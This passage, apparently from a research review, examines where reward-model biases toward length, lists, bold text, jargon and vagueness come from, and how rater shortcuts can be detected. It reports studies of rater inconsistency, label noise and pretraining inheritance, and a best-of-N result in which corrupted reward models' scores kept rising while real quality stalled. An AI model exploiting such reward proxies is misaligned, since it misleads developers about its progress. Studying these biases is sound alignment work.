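The model favoured the four features that were more common in preferred answers and disfavoured the two that were less common. If its preferences were unrelated to these frequencies, all six directions would match only one time in 64. But Zephyr, a model trained by a different method, chose the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, although exclamation marks were slightly rarer in the preferred answers it had learned from.

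The win rates in the last column show the direction of FsfairX's bias, but measuring its size requires the gap in scores. The win rates therefore can't show that FsfairX turned a small preference for bold text into an enormous one. When two answers are identical apart from bold text, even a tiny bonus for bold decides the comparison. Suppose raters would choose the bold version 55% of the time. A reward model that reproduced this preference exactly would score the bold version 0.2 points higher, and would then choose it in 100% of the pairs.

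Zhang and colleagues also removed every example containing bold text or lists from about 72,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. A reward model trained on the rest showed no preference for lists, choosing them 51% of the time. Adding roughly 100 pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. When they added the same share of pairs favouring bold text, the model chose bold text 88% of the time, up from 57.5%.

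One determined rater could supply 100 pairs, but the rest of the data contained no lists, so nothing in it contradicted the new examples. In an ordinary data set, thousands of other pairs with lists would dilute their effect. The 57.5% for bold text came from a model that had never seen a labelled example with bold text. With 200 test pairs, that figure is only just distinguishable from chance, but it may reflect something the model learned in earlier training.

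The labels can also come from an AI model. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually favoured these features more strongly than people did. In a data set with GPT-4 as the judge, 43% of preferred answers contained bold text, against 17% of rejected ones. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, the figures were much closer, at 7.6% and 4.5%. A reward model trained on AI feedback may therefore have learned a shortcut that no human rater used.

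### People, training data and reward models side by side

Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to comparing all three sources. They gave the counterfactual pairs described earlier to people and to four reward models, and examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, the collection of comparisons that all four models were trained on.

People and models agreed most closely on lists. The models chose the version with more structure in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. Lists also won 65.5% of the training-data pairs in which only one answer was a list.

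The reward models favored three other cues more than people did. They chose the longer version 60% of the time, against 34% for people, and the version with more jargon 48% of the time, against 21%. They also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They were slightly less inclined than people to choose the flattering version. The average correlation between a cue and the choice was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

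The reward models may have exaggerated weak patterns in their training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest. But the people in the experiment had little reason to take shortcuts, and the researchers themselves did the rating for vagueness. The people who labelled the training data may have been more rushed. The Skywork dataset also combines several sources, and not all of its labels come from people.

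The figures for jargon fit all three explanations. When only one answer contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54% of the time in the training data and 21% on the rewritten pairs. The reward models' figure was between these, at 48%. The original labellers may have been easier to impress, or jargon may tend to accompany expertise in ordinary answers but be only clutter when a rewrite adds it.

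The training labels explain less about the models' preference for length than about their preference for lists. The correlation between length and choices was about the same in the training sample as in people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. On those pairs, people usually chose the shorter version, while the models usually chose the longer one. The labels could still contain a preference for length that appears only after accounting for other features, but the learner is a more plausible source here than it is for lists.

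Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by training the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 new examples per cue. To make each example, they took a pair in which neither answer had the cue, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. These examples taught the models that adding the cue doesn't make a worse answer the better one.

| Cue | Change in how often models chose the version with the cue (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
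|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Disagreement with people clearly fell for vagueness and jargon, but the other three changes could be due to chance. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

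The method always trains models against a cue, so it works poorly where people like the cue. Models' ratings of lists already matched people's, and training the models against lists may have made the match worse. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested had the same problem on a larger scale, as they had come to penalise length.

### A length ordering from random labels

A bias can also appear when the labels contain no rule. Wu, whose swapped-answer experiment tested people's memory of their own choices, also exchanged the winner and loser in a random share of 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on unaltered labels. With half the labels swapped, each answer in a pair is equally likely to be labeled the winner, so the labels contain no information about what people preferred.

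| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy, smaller model (points) | Linear correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

If random swaps weakened every feature's influence equally, the correlation would have stayed at 0.16. Its rise to 0.29 suggests that the noise weakened the influence of length less than that of subtler features. In the worked example, raters who flipped coins reduced the weight on quality without giving length any weight. But Wu's result shows that a real learner can become more dependent on length when raters are merely careless.

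With half the labels swapped, the linear correlation fell back to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together near zero. But the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.39. Wu presents this as growth from the original 0.16, but that figure was a linear correlation, so the comparison exaggerates the change. The 0.39 is still striking, because the labels did not reward ranking answers by length.

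The ordering must therefore come mostly from the learner. This may be because language models represent length so prominently that even small, meaningless adjustments make scores vary with length. Such adjustments could favour short answers in one training run and long ones in another, so the result does not prove a built-in preference for length.

Mistakes on close pairs did more damage than mistakes on clear ones. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, once on the pairs with the largest gap in score and once on those with the smallest. In the smaller model, swapping labels on the clear pairs reversed 23% of its choices on new pairs, and swapping them on the close pairs reversed 40%. If raters mostly take shortcuts when they can't easily decide, as research on response sets suggests, their errors would fall mainly on close pairs and so do more damage.

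Wu also tested corrupted reward models in best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from samples of increasing size, and the model trained on intact labels rated the picks. As the samples grew, these ratings rose by 0.335 points when no labels had been swapped, but not at all when half had been. Yet every corrupted model's own scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

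The judge in this test was a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, and it slightly favoured longer answers. The experiment therefore measures how far the corrupted models departed from the intact one, not how people would have rated the answers.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that learning survives in ten leading reward models. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

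Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "success" and "freedom". The underlying language models already differed in the same direction before preference training.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model, using the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In other runs, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Other researchers' Gemma and Llama reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons,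 although those models were trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

Raters can't be responsible for the difference between two models trained on the same labels. Christian and colleagues showed that labels adjust preferences a model already has, and that tens of thousands of comparisons may not be enough to replace those preferences. But they studied the values expressed in single words, not length or formatting, so they have not shown that reward models inherit a preference for long answers.

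### How much can be traced to raters?

No one can yet say what percentage of a reward model's bias comes from raters, and it probably varies by cue. The evidence that raters are the source is strongest for lists, which people favour in ordinary votes and on counterfactual pairs, and which also won more often in the training data. It is weaker for length, since that bias appeared in RLCD without human labels, and developers have reversed it by changing the data. For jargon and vagueness, the models' preferences differ from those of attentive people, but the original labellers may not have been attentive.

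Even when a bias comes from people's choices, it may reflect a taste rather than a shortcut. *BiasReducer* (2026) offers a useful test with 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A reward model that gets these pairs wrong is favoring length or formatting where voters did not. But the test treats the votes as correct, and some of those voters may have been careless too.

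The missing comparison would extend the experiment proposed earlier, in which hurried and unhurried raters judge the same pairs. Researchers would train the same language model several times on each group's labels, then use counterfactual pairs to measure how many points each reward model adds for length or formatting. In the worked example, the hurried raters' labels would give a length weight of 1.03 and the careful raters' labels would give zero, so haste would cause the whole bias. If the careful labels gave 0.80 instead, haste would account for only 0.23, and the rest would come from the raters' tastes, the choice of pairs or the learner.

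## How can a shortcut rule be detected in raters' labels?

Suppose Ines's employer suspects that she has started to pick the longer answer without reading. The employer has a record of her choice on each of 200 pairs of answers and the time she took. The simplest check is to show her some of the pairs again and see whether she makes the same choices.

### Showing a pair again

The employer can repeat a pair unchanged, swap the positions of the two answers on the screen, or reword them without changing what they say. If Ines then chooses differently, something besides the content probably affected at least one of her choices. The table gives the share of pairs in which each of four invented raters would pick the same answer as before. The careful rater picks the better answer nine times in ten, and her mistakes are independent. In the last column, the employer has padded the shorter answer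 until it is the longer one.

| Rater | Same pair again | Sides swapped | Reworded, same length | Shorter answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Showing the same pair of answers twice exposes a rater who picks at random, and swapping the answers' positions exposes one who always picks the left. But a rater who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score on the first three tests, higher than a careful rater, because those tests measure only consistency. Only padding an answer with extra words exposes the length rule, and the employer has to suspect that rule already to try this test.

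Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that training could give more weight to labels from consistent raters, though they acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee a valid judgement. If some of the most consistent raters follow a length rule, their proposal would also give that rule more weight.

For routine work, they recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, the careful rater's 82% has a standard error of about 9 points, which is precise enough to find someone who answers at random but not to rank competent raters.

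### Repeated and reworded items in two data sets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two public data sets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

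Neither figure cleanly measures how often people change their minds. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a different answer to the same prompt can deserve a different score. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since a wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs gives 55%. The average difference the researchers report for PRISM, 23.7 points, fits the higher rate better. If four pairs in five differed by less than 15 points, the rest would need to differ by about 59 points or more on average to produce that figure.

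The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, people had scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

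The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request that used different technical terms.

Two of these pairs also show the difference between a shared leaning and individual noise. For the reactor prompts, 24% of people changed their score by more than 30 points and the average fell from 80 to 65, so the wording moved many people in the same direction. For two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, 22% changed their score by that much, but the average moved by only one point because the changes cancelled out. But some people may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts, since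 one is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power.

For the strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases in PRISM where the same person had given the same answer from the same AI model scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such cases and sorted them by reading the content.

| What the researchers inferred | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
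| An opinion constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| A failure of measurement | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent. They excluded cases in which people gave the same score twice, so the figure doesn't show that raters lack a real opinion more than half the time. The researchers also sorted the cases largely by subject. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in the first group because they could think of no preference that anyone might have about them. But a person with a real opinion of a greeting might still give scores of 10, 50 and 100 by moving the slider carelessly.

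### Are consistent raters better raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent people lean in a particular direction. Since nobody had scored the same PluriHarms prompt twice, they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that person's scores picked at random

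A ratio well below 1 means that the person scores prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio of about 1 means that the theme makes no difference. People in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than people in the other half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so an employer could not screen for it by hiring on those characteristics.

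Li and colleagues simulated small panels to see whether inconsistent raters could change the labels. They repeatedly drew five people and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent people reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but the detailed results suggest a lower figure. Panels of consistent people reversed 17 of the 150 labels, and panels of inconsistent people reversed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so filtering alone would reverse about 11%. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, whose labels are easier to reverse than those of ordinary prompts.

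A habit of calling everything harmful wouldn't make a person look consistent on this measure. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding. If someone scores every prompt between 90 and 100, their scores vary about as much within a theme as across themes, so the ratio comes out near 1.

This ratio can make a rater who scores by topic look more reliable than one who reads closely, because it is lower when scores vary less within a theme. Suppose one rater gives 90 to anything about weapons and 20 to anything about money. The scores don't vary within a theme, so the ratio is zero, and even harmless questions about weapons raise the rater's average. Another rater reads more closely, and gives 15 to a question about the history of a weapon and 95 to a request for help building one. That rater's ratio could be close to 1.

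Alternatively, people with strict views may also apply them steadily. PluriHarms contains the data to test this, because Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, from completely harmless to unmistakably harmful, before they selected the final prompts. If the consistent people were using a topic rule, then within a theme, their scores should depend less on the level of harm than other people's do.

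### Time on the page, and what raters say

Response times can show that a rater didn't read the answers. If Ines reads 250 words a minute, two answers totalling 750 words take her three minutes, so a choice after 20 seconds means she skipped most of the text. An employer can also check whether she takes longer when the answers are longer, because a rater who only looks at which answer is longer needs about the same time for every pair.

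Timing checks miss raters who leave the page open while doing something else, and conscientious raters who use a shortcut, such as an essay marker who takes off marks because a good essay is short. A fast choice also doesn't reveal which cue the rater used. The behavioural traces that Malaviya and colleagues collected from crowd workers, such as keystrokes and copied text, have similar limits, and most of these traces apply to writing questions, not to choosing answers.

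Response times are more informative when combined with choices. *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability* uses a model of decision-making to estimate how much weight people give taste and health when choosing food, and which they consider sooner. Without a prompt to think about health, people gave taste more weight and considered it earlier. Prompts to think about health increased its weight. The pattern held across five sessions. A similar model might show whether Ines considers length before accuracy, though it would need many accurately timed choices from her.

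Researchers can also record what people look at. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes an experiment that combined eye tracking with an analysis of people's choices. Eye tracking would show whether a rater reached the last paragraph, but not whether they took it into account.

Interviews can uncover rules that nobody thought to test. The Estonian annotator who scored advertisements as more subjective revealed that rule in an interview. Repeating items would not have exposed it. But people know only some of their own reasons, as the experiment with swapped answers showed, and a rater paid to follow instructions has a motive not to mention a shortcut.

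### Policy capturing

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists used a method called policy capturing to study how doctors and other experts reached their judgements, instead of relying on the experts' own explanations. They gave one person many cases that varied in several cues and fitted a regression to that person's judgements. The size of each cue's weight indicated how closely the judgements followed that cue. Kenneth Hammond pioneered the method in the 1950s and took the underlying idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik.

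In a 1968 study, Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer asked nine radiologists to judge from descriptions of X-rays how likely a stomach ulcer was to be malignant. All nine had learned to look for seven signs. Each judged 96 cases twice, but only two radiologists showed statistical evidence of using all seven signs. Three seemed to use three, and one seemed to use two.

The same method works for Ines's 200 pairs, if experts have marked the better answer in each. Suppose that the longer answer is better in half the pairs, and that she makes these choices:

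| Pairs | Picks the longer answer when it is better | Picks the longer answer when it is worse | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Last 100 | 46 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The weights come from the log-odds of her choosing the longer answer. In the first hundred pairs, these are ln(45/5) = 2.20 when the longer answer is better and ln(10/40) = −1.39 when it is worse. Length helps the longer answer in both cases, while quality helps it in the first and hurts it in the second, so the length weight is half the sum of the two numbers and the quality weight is half their difference.

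Instead of fitting each half separately, an analyst can fit all 200 choices at once, using the earlier formula for a rater's choices but letting the weights a and b change:

P(picks longer) = σ((a + a′t) × quality + (b + b′t) × length)

Quality is 1 if the longer answer is better and −1 if it is worse, and length is 1 in every pair. The variable t is 0 in the first hundred pairs and 1 in the last hundred, and b′ is the change in the length weight. For Ines, b′ is about 1.0 with a standard error of about 0.4, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. If t instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the session, the same formula estimates a gradual drift.

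A settling rule would produce this pattern, whereas inattention alone would have shrunk both weights. The employer can check whether she was just tired by fitting the same regression to the next morning's pairs. A length weight near 0.4 would suggest tiredness, and one near 1.4 would suggest that the rule has settled.

Researchers in other fields already estimate cue weights that change over time. *A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes* describes an experiment in which people judged cartoon figures in five blocks of trials, with a separate regression for each person and block. Most of the change came from people working out which cue mattered most. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* uses a model whose weights can vary from one trial to the next. As the mice learned their task, the weight on the relevant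 cue grew, and the weights on a preferred side and on earlier trials shrank towards zero. Ines's record would show roughly the reverse, with the weight on what is relevant shrinking and the weight on something irrelevant growing.

### What policy capturing can miss

Policy capturing needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the rater. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and a careful rater picks the better answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is longer. She then picks the longer answer in 74% of pairs. A regression that leaves out quality would give her a length weight of about 1.05, even though she ignores length.

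Cues that usually occur together, such as length and headings, are as hard for an analyst to separate as they are for a reward model, even when the regression includes quality. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for comparing raw weights because, unlike some other measures of importance, they should stay the same when the correlations between cues change. But it is still safer to choose pairs in which the cues vary independently.

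Small samples can cause a different error, making a cue that the rater uses look unused. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, criticises researchers who treat a cue as unused whenever its weight is not statistically significant. In one study, livestock judges rating breeding pigs seemed to use an average of 10.1 of 11 cues when they made 128 judgements, but only 0.9 when they made 16. Yet many of the cues were more strongly related to the judgements in the smaller set. If Ines had judged only 40 pairs, in the same proportions, the change in her length weight would be about the size of its standard error, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the weight had not changed.

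This problem also affects what researchers have concluded about how well people know their own rules. People usually say they use more cues than a regression detects, but this gap may partly reflect too few cases, not only poor insight. In one experiment that Beckstead reviews, 35 of 77 students recognised their own set of weights among several other people's, so some may know more about their rules than they can put into words. However, the researchers had shown non-significant weights as zeros, and most students said they had used the zeros as clues, which weakens this evidence.

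A regression also assumes that people add up cues, but they may instead check one and stop. Beckstead describes a comparison of regressions and simple-rule models fitted to medical practitioners' decisions. The regressions implied that the practitioners used 3.1 cues on average, while the simple-rule models implied 1.2. Beckstead's test for deciding between models is which better predicts judgements not used to fit them.

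Policy capturing can find a length rule that consistency tests miss, but a large weight on length doesn't show whether Ines is taking a shortcut or prefers detail. The employer has to vary how much time or information she has to find out which.

### Reading rules out of a whole data set

Policy capturing requires a list of cues, and an analyst may leave out the one that matters. Two newer methods look for the cues automatically in thousands of comparisons.

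Movva and colleagues first turn each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of answers, they subtract one list from the other, then train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The network has only 32 features to describe all the pairs, and on average only four can be active for any one pair. This encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable difference, such as using lists instead of paragraphs.

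A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature. To check the description, another model reads 300 new pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate with its activity. These features scored 0.67 on average at predicting choices, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

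Movva and colleagues estimated personal weights for raters in Community Alignment, which amounts to policy capturing on a large scale. Raters disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or lists. Lists were clearly more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, a minority that an average across the whole data set would hide.

Reading the features as rules can be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A general dislike of environmentalism seemed unlikely, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

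Movva and colleagues also point out that the features they identify may not be what caused people's choices. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because their text representation is unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The method can therefore show that people choose answers with lists, but not that the lists lead them to choose wrong answers.

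Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to guess the rules directly. In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from the comparisons to the principles:

1. A language model reads each pair and the human choice, and suggests principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
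2. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and notes which answer it favours.
4. The researchers keep the principles that best reproduce the human choices.

They first tried the method on invented data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles it produced often closely matched the rules. They then used about 13,000 human choices to test principles that might indicate bias. Picking the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" reproduced 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. Picking the numbered list reproduced 62% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM, in the pairs where that principle applied.

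The 57% is an average, so it doesn't show how many raters followed a length rule. Perhaps none did, and the longer answers were slightly better. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method cannot show whether raters used a principle, and that different sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well. They also produced a set of principles for each of two visitors to Chatbot Arena. Each set helped to reproduce that visitor's choices but not the other's. However, the visitors had made only 9 and 12 choices, and the researchers tested each set on the same choices they had used to produce it.

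Movva and colleagues compared the two methods and found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own. Their method also detected the strong dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena, which the other method missed.

Other researchers apply similar tools to the reward model instead of the labels. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score is a weighted sum of features that a language model can describe. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides a reward model into specialised parts and describes in plain language what each part does. Such tools can show that a reward model favours length, but not whether that preference came from the raters. To find out, researchers need to trace the same rule from the raters' choices to the reward model's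 scores.

### A test of the whole chain

The comparison of hurried and unhurried judgements proposed earlier could do this. A full version would have four steps:

1. Researchers collect pairs in which length and quality vary independently, and experts mark the better answer in each.
2. Raters judge every pair quickly, with a short time limit. Some weeks later, the same people judge the same pairs with plenty of time, a way to check facts, and a request to explain each choice.
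3. The researchers train reward models on the quick labels and on the careful ones, starting from the same language model and repeating each training run several times.
4. They test all the reward models on counterfactual pairs. Some pairs differ only in length, and others only in a planted error.

Policy capturing on both sets of labels would show whether haste made the raters rely more on length, and the counterfactual pairs would show whether the reward models learned the difference. If the raters' length weights fell when they had more time but the reward models' did not, the models' length bias would probably come from the learner or the starting model.

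The quick judgements have to come first, because people who have studied a pair carefully can't forget what they found. But a rater may change their choice the second time just because the pair is familiar, or keep it to seem consistent. These effects can be measured by having a comparison group judge quickly both times. Asking for reasons could also change what people look for, as it seemed to do with the markers who counted linking words, so another group should have the extra time without having to write anything.

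Quick labels will also contain more random mistakes, and in Wu's experiment, random mistakes alone strengthened the relation between score and length. The researchers should therefore make a third set of labels by copying the careful ones and swapping the winner and loser in randomly chosen pairs, until this set agrees with the experts no more often than the quick labels do. Suppose length counts for 10% as much as quality in reward models trained on the careful labels, 20% in those trained on the careful labels with added mistakes, and 65% in those trained on the quick labels. Random error would account for 10 of the 55 points between the careful and quick labels, and the raters' length rule for most of the other 45.

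The cost would be moderate by industry standards. If a careful judgement takes nine minutes, as Ines's first one did, 10,000 of them would take 1,500 hours and cost $22,500 at $15 an hour. The experts, the quick labels and the comparison groups would cost extra.

None of the studies described here carries out all four steps, though several include parts of them. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned raters to different task layouts and trained classifiers on each set of labels, but did not vary how much time raters had. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same counterfactual pairs to people and to reward models, but those models had learned from other people's labels. Ghafouri and colleagues trained no reward models and left open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve one.

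## Can task design, reward-model fixes or AI judges remove the shortcuts?

Ines's employer could change her task, discard some of her labels, correct the reward model after training, or replace her with an AI judge. Any of these might weaken a length rule, but several would also weaken a preference for detail that she would still hold after thinking for an hour.

### Changing the task

Shorter batches should help if raters take shortcuts because they are tired. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh. Two of the annotators produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch on, which is also when agreement fell most steeply. They seem to have been labelling with less attention, although runs also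 lengthen when neighbouring texts are alike. Shorter batches would do less to change habits that raters bring with them, as the crowd workers whom Malaviya and colleagues studied seem to have done.

Giving each rater a separate random order is cheap and keeps order effects from being shared, but it does nothing about a length rule.

A "no difference" button gives raters who have no opinion an alternative to picking the longer answer. In the worked example, hurried raters made 30% of the judgements, and length got two-thirds as much weight as quality. If those raters pressed the button instead and the developers left out the ties, the quality weight would rise to 2.20 and the length weight would fall to zero. But the button also lets raters finish a pair without reading it. Perhaps for this reason, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) tells raters to use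 the tie option "very, very rarely".

Discarding ties also wastes evidence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons collected for NVIDIA. Raters had no tie option, but their ratings sometimes averaged to a tie, and the team left those pairs out of reward-model training. Yet if people find a long and a short answer equally good, that suggests the extra length adds nothing. Counting such a tie as half a win for each answer would pull the length weight towards zero.

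Another option is for one person to write the prompt and another to judge the answers. Lambert credits this idea to the researcher John Schulman and presents it as a way to avoid rewarding sycophancy. It fits the finding that Chatbot Arena visitors, who judge answers to their own questions, favour agreement even when their moral claim is invalid. But the second person may not know what the first one needed. Long conversations also become impractical, because somebody has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

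Many projects make raters explain their choices. Wang and colleagues asked for 10 to 50 words per choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment data, describes asking for written reasons for 28% of the labels in the main phase. Reviewers graded the reasons, and the project removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed its checks. This can catch raters who paste in text or have an AI system write it. The reasons are weaker evidence of how the other raters chose, because people in Wu's experiment readily justified answers they had just rejected. The text-span project asks raters to highlight passages and explain the highlights before they choose, which makes it harder to pick an answer first and find reasons later. But raters may still highlight whatever is easiest to point to, as Lumley's essay markers did with missing conjunctions.

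### Rubrics and separate scores

Instructions often don't specify what makes an answer good, especially when the raters are experts. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts sometimes judge citations by lazy heuristics. It suggests clear rubrics, along with tools that show the relevant passage from a cited source. These tools make checking faster, so raters have less reason to skip it.

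In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with choosing between pairs of answers. They had an AI model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and recruited 51 lawyers to assess them. Each lawyer compared answers in pairs on some tasks, and on others scored each answer against a detailed rubric written by legal experts. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and a typical comparison took 1.9 minutes. Rubric scores put that answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring took 4.7 minutes per answer.

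The pairwise method seems to win easily, but the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues separate the effects of length (L) and everything else (Q) by assuming that only the sign of L changes:

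70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the better answer's original lead over 50% was associated with its length. If the lawyers had simply picked the longer answer, they would have chosen the better one 99% of the time, so length was not their only criterion. The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful material, as legal work often needs space for exceptions and edge cases. If so, part of L reflects quality.

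The rubric scores hardly followed length. They favoured the better answer only 54% of the time, and since the better answer was nearly always the longer one, they couldn't have favoured the longer one much more often. The rubrics seem to have removed the influence of length along with most of the lawyers' ability to tell the answers apart. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the criteria may not have matched the differences the researchers had built in, and other rubrics might do better.

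Coyne recommends scoring accuracy, clarity and tone separately, which should stop raters from judging one quality by another. The main risk is the halo effect, in which raters who like one feature score the others higher too. Yang and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of rubrics.

### Teaching people to choose as the formula assumes

When people don't choose the way a reward model's formula assumes, researchers usually look for a better formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the choices instead. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game and then compared short vehicle routes. In one illustration of the scoring, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and the destination adds 50.

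One formula assumes that people compare the points earned along each route. Another assumes that they compare how far the decisions on each route fell short of the best ones available. Suppose one vehicle collects a coin while driving away from the destination, and another drives towards the destination without reaching it. The first earns more points but makes worse decisions.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one formula or the other. They showed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. To encourage the points formula, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For the decisions formula, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. They then fitted a reward to the choices and checked whether a vehicle trained on it more often drove nearly perfectly.

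| What changed | Formula | People with and without the change | Choices fitted the formula better | Learned reward worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Points | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number displayed | Decisions | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 and 10 | Yes | No |
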